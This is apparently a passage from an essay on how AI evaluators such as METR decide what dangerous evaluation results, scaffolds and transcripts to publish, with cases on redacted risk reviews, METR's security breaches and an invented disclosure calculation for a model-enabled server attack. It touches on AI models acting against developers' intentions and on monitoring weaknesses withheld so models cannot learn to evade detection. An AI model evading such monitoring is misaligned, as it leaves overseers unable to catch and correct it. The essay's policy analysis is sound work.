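| The scaffold and elicitation method | Data hazard: people can reuse them in products and attacks | The means to repeat the test, or to see that a poor set-up caused a low score |
| The dangerous output, such as a working attack | Data hazard: a criminal can use it immediately | Proof that it works, and details that someone may need to fix the problem |

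Even the fact that a test took place can reveal information. When a company lends METR an unreleased model, staff refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda" and call its developer the "playful-panda lab". In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) also warns staff not to confirm that they *lack* access to something, because an outsider can then work out by elimination what they do have. But this secrecy also means that nobody outside can ask about the result of a test they have never heard of. Announcing the test once the model is on sale avoids most of the problem.

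The wording of a result matters too, because an exaggerated headline can attract as many imitators as an accurate one. METR expected many people to see only the graph from its 2025 study, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, so it put as much context as it could into the graph's title and subtitle. It regretted not having been clearer about its time-horizon research, which many readers took to be about all tasks rather than software tasks that a computer can score. Leaving out the short summary would not have helped, because somebody who knew less would probably have written one. Careful wording has fewer drawbacks than any other safeguard, because outsiders lose nothing by it.

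Transcripts are harder to handle because the passages that prove a result are often the ones a criminal would want. An evaluator can remove the dangerous transcripts and publish a random sample of the rest. Examples picked by hand could make the model look better or worse than it is.

### What became of ARC Evals' secrecy

Besides keeping techniques private by default, Barnes planned in 2023 to delay publishing work until it no longer seemed likely to speed anything up. She also planned a safety oversight board of people who were not too invested in the project. They would check her team's case that the project added little risk and that its benefits outweighed its downsides. METR has announced no such board in its *Updates*, which go back to June 2023, so either the plan lapsed or the board has worked privately. Without a board, the people excited about a result also decide whether it is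 safe to publish.

ARC Evals' August 2023 report left out the transcripts and the details of the agents, so readers had to trust that the failures were due to the model itself. When a commenter got GPT-4 to do the dog-counting task that ARC's agent had failed, nobody outside ARC could check why the agent had failed. The secrecy probably did little to slow startups, which could already build on AutoGPT. Secrecy was easier to justify for tasks such as phishing, where a transcript could have given a criminal a usable script.

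METR has since become much more open about its methods. It publishes its agents and, eventually, much of its other work. When it tests an unreleased model, it makes a secret copy of the agent's code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. Its strictest rules therefore now protect AI companies' secrets rather than its own techniques. Publishing general-purpose agents makes sense because the companies have better ones. But a technique for drawing out a neglected dangerous skill should still be kept private by default, because no company is likely to have found it already.

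METR has tried to make its time-horizon chart less of a contest. One of its researchers, speaking personally, pointed out that METR publishes no leaderboard and that the original paper did not colour the models by company. Readers lose very little from these choices, but the choices also achieve little, because anyone can rank the models from the published numbers. METR also keeps many of its tasks private, mostly so that companies can't train on them. Readers lose more from this, because outsiders can't check whether those tasks are realistic. The researcher had considered publishing less often, seeking less publicity or making a worse benchmark, but found none of these options appealing at the time.

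### Telling only those who can act

Another option is to report dangerous findings privately. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell governments about their training methods and upcoming models. Developers would also report test results, accidents and evidence of dangerous capabilities to governments, other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own. Government recipients would need to be able to keep secrets, understand the findings, act on them and stay impartial.

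Under this scheme, criminals and investors learn nothing unless somebody leaks the news. But the companies best able to reproduce the ability do learn of it, and they do a large share of the world's AI work. Keeping training methods from rivals limits the damage, though Kolt and colleagues admit that it is hard to decide which methods to withhold. For example, a technique for making a model behave as intended may also make it more capable.

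Small defenders lose the most when findings are reported privately. A hospital outside the scheme gets no warning, and voters can't tell whether their government ignored a warning. Private reporting therefore works best when a few recipients can fix the problem for everyone, as when one developer can patch a program that thousands of companies use.

### A committee for dangerous biology

Biologists have tried a middle course, in which outsiders can apply to see what a paper leaves out. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check that customers aren't ordering the genetic code for something dangerous, such as a toxin. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether this software would recognise harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The Microsoft-led team found that it often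 did not, and worked privately with the software's makers to improve it before publishing in *Science*. On average, the improved software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team ran the whole test on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

The paper reports the weakness but omits the data and code that would help someone exploit it. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds this material and sorts it into tiers by danger, from summaries to working software. Applicants say who they are, where they work and why they want the material. A committee of biosecurity experts then judges whether they are legitimate scientists with a relevant project. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality promise. IBBIS can release material more widely once it is no longer dangerous. Microsoft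 gave IBBIS money to keep the scheme running.

A qualified sceptic can therefore check the result, which nobody could do with the list of toxic molecules that Ekins refused to share. But a committee that considers where applicants work will more easily approve a professor at a famous university than an independent researcher. A signed agreement also doesn't stop a thief from copying the files later. And IBBIS isn't fully independent of the work that outsiders may want to check, because someone who works there co-wrote the paper.

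AI evaluators could use a similar scheme for transcripts and working attacks. It suits scaffolds less well, because a better public one may appear before the committee has finished reviewing an application. It also doesn't address the idea hazard. Everyone who read the paper learned that redesigned proteins could get past the checks, and a DNA company that hadn't updated its software was still vulnerable.

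### Redacted reviews

An AI company that lets outsiders examine its secrets usually wants some control over what they publish. METR therefore puts a short statement at the top of its reviews about what the company removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR says that no further redacted information was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

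In a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used Anthropic's internal version of the report to assess its claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same overall conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much.

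Anthropic had a defensible reason for some of these omissions. It left specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public report so they would not end up in search indexes or training data, where a future model might learn to avoid detection. It could have vetoed or cut the METR review, but it made no redactions.

Anthropic cut much more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions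 were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

As Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons may be true, but because they can apply to the same details, a company can cite the risk of acceleration to withhold almost anything a competitor would like to know, including things that embarrass the company.

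Anthropic's omission of one estimate from its public report in August is hard to defend on these grounds. The report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Publishing that the estimate was close to two would have shown the public how near the company was to its own threshold without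 helping a rival build anything.

Much therefore depends on who decides what to redact. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement, which gives a METR team roughly the access employees have. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) quotes the terms, under which Anthropic can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. This gives Anthropic a reason not to abuse its right to redact, but only if METR is willing to criticise a company whose cooperation it needs.

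### Whether evaluators can keep a secret

Withholding a method achieves nothing if somebody steals it. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes in detail the two attacks METR suffered that year.

In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app written largely by AI. A bug silently turned off the app's login, leaving it open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching lists of newly registered websites. The attacker asked one of the agents for its access key, then used the key for three weeks to run models, which would have cost about $600,000 at normal prices. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use huge amounts of computation, and because the developer had given it free credits, so it received no bill. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access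 to anything sensitive.

The May attack came closer to the material that evaluators most need to protect. Hackers who may have been looking for access to leading models tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to search for flaws. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer. A bug made unpublished results accessible, and the database included some output from sensitive models that should not have been there. An outside security researcher reported the bug and received a reward. The hackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they found the bug or took private data.

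A tool that METR had built to be open nearly leaked its secrets. METR now keeps its public applications on separate systems, so a mistake in one can't expose internal data. It has also hired a head of security, added spending alerts and begun reviewing any application a researcher wants to put online. A small evaluator might not be able to afford all this, and would do better not to collect secrets it can't protect.

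METR's categories for sensitive data may also have a gap. They rank information mostly by how secret the model is, so a transcript from an ordinary public model belongs in the second-lowest of four categories, even if the model does something dangerous in it. METR says the scheme is simplified, and the scheme does treat models with their safeguards disabled as sensitive. But to prevent misuse, evaluators need to consider what a reader could learn from a transcript as well as whose model produced it.

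METR published its account of the attacks on August 31, more than five months after the first one began. METR sensibly investigated first, and it had to avoid helping anyone still probing its systems. But other researchers running agents on hastily built websites could have benefited from a warning in April. METR could have told them to check their logins without mentioning its own systems.

### A worked decision

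In an invented example, a nonprofit evaluator discovers that a commercially available model can take over a type of backup server used by many small companies. The model fails in all 20 attempts with a public scaffold but succeeds in nine of 20 with the evaluator's own scaffold.

The evaluator first checks what people already know. AISI and others have shown that models can take over networks, so the general idea is not new. The evaluator searches papers, code-sharing sites and criminal forums, and finds no sign that anyone has used a model against these servers. It doesn't ask other laboratories about them, because asking would reveal the finding. It also doesn't assume that the public scaffold is harmless, because a method that works one time in ten will still fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time.

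Next it estimates how soon somebody else will make the same discovery. It gives two experienced engineers the model and a test server for a month, without telling them the method, and they make no progress. But a newer model succeeds once in 20 attempts with the public scaffold, so ordinary progress is making the discovery easier. The staff guess that criminals have a 25% chance of finding the attack within 12 weeks.

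Meanwhile, the evaluator tells the server's manufacturer, the AI company and the national cybersecurity agency about the flaw. It gives the manufacturer the full method to help with the repair. The manufacturer needs six weeks to write a patch, and most customers will take another six to install it. The AI company can start blocking similar attacks on its own service sooner.

The evaluator still has to choose between warning the public now and waiting 12 weeks. Suppose that criminals who had the method would break into ten companies a week until week 12. If the evaluator announced the result but withheld the method, the criminals might take four weeks to work it out and then break into 80 companies in the remaining eight weeks. If half the customers disconnected their servers after the warning, the number would fall to 40. Releasing the scaffold as well would save the criminals those four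 weeks and raise the number to 60.

If the evaluator waits, the criminals have to find the attack themselves. Suppose that if they do, it happens halfway through the 12 weeks on average, which leaves six weeks for 60 break-ins. With p as the chance that they find it,

expected break-ins from waiting = 60 × p

At p = 0.25, this comes to 15, so waiting is much better than an immediate announcement. Waiting would be worse only if p were above two thirds. The evaluator therefore waits, but it will publish at once if anyone sees the attack in use, because silence would then mainly keep customers from protecting themselves. It also sets the publication date in advance so that the manufacturer can't keep asking for more time.

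In week 12 the evaluator repeats the test on a patched server, and the model fails every time. The evaluator then chooses to publish the least revealing report that will still get customers to act. In it, the evaluator names the server and the patch, says that a model on sale succeeded in nine of 20 attempts after substantial elicitation, and explains how to look for signs of a break-in. The evaluator withholds the scaffold, the transcripts and the attack, along with the name of the model, which customers don't need and criminals could use. Because withholding the name spares the AI company some embarrassment, the evaluator commits to naming the model in three months.

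Readers can't repeat the test, so the evaluator has the cybersecurity agency and a competing evaluator repeat it under a confidentiality agreement, and names both in the report. The evaluator also publishes a hash of the full findings so that anyone can later confirm they haven't changed. Two outsiders who gain nothing from the publicity approve the plan, as Barnes intended for her own team. The evaluator keeps the scaffold private until an ordinary model performs as well with public software, and tests each new model to find out when that happens.
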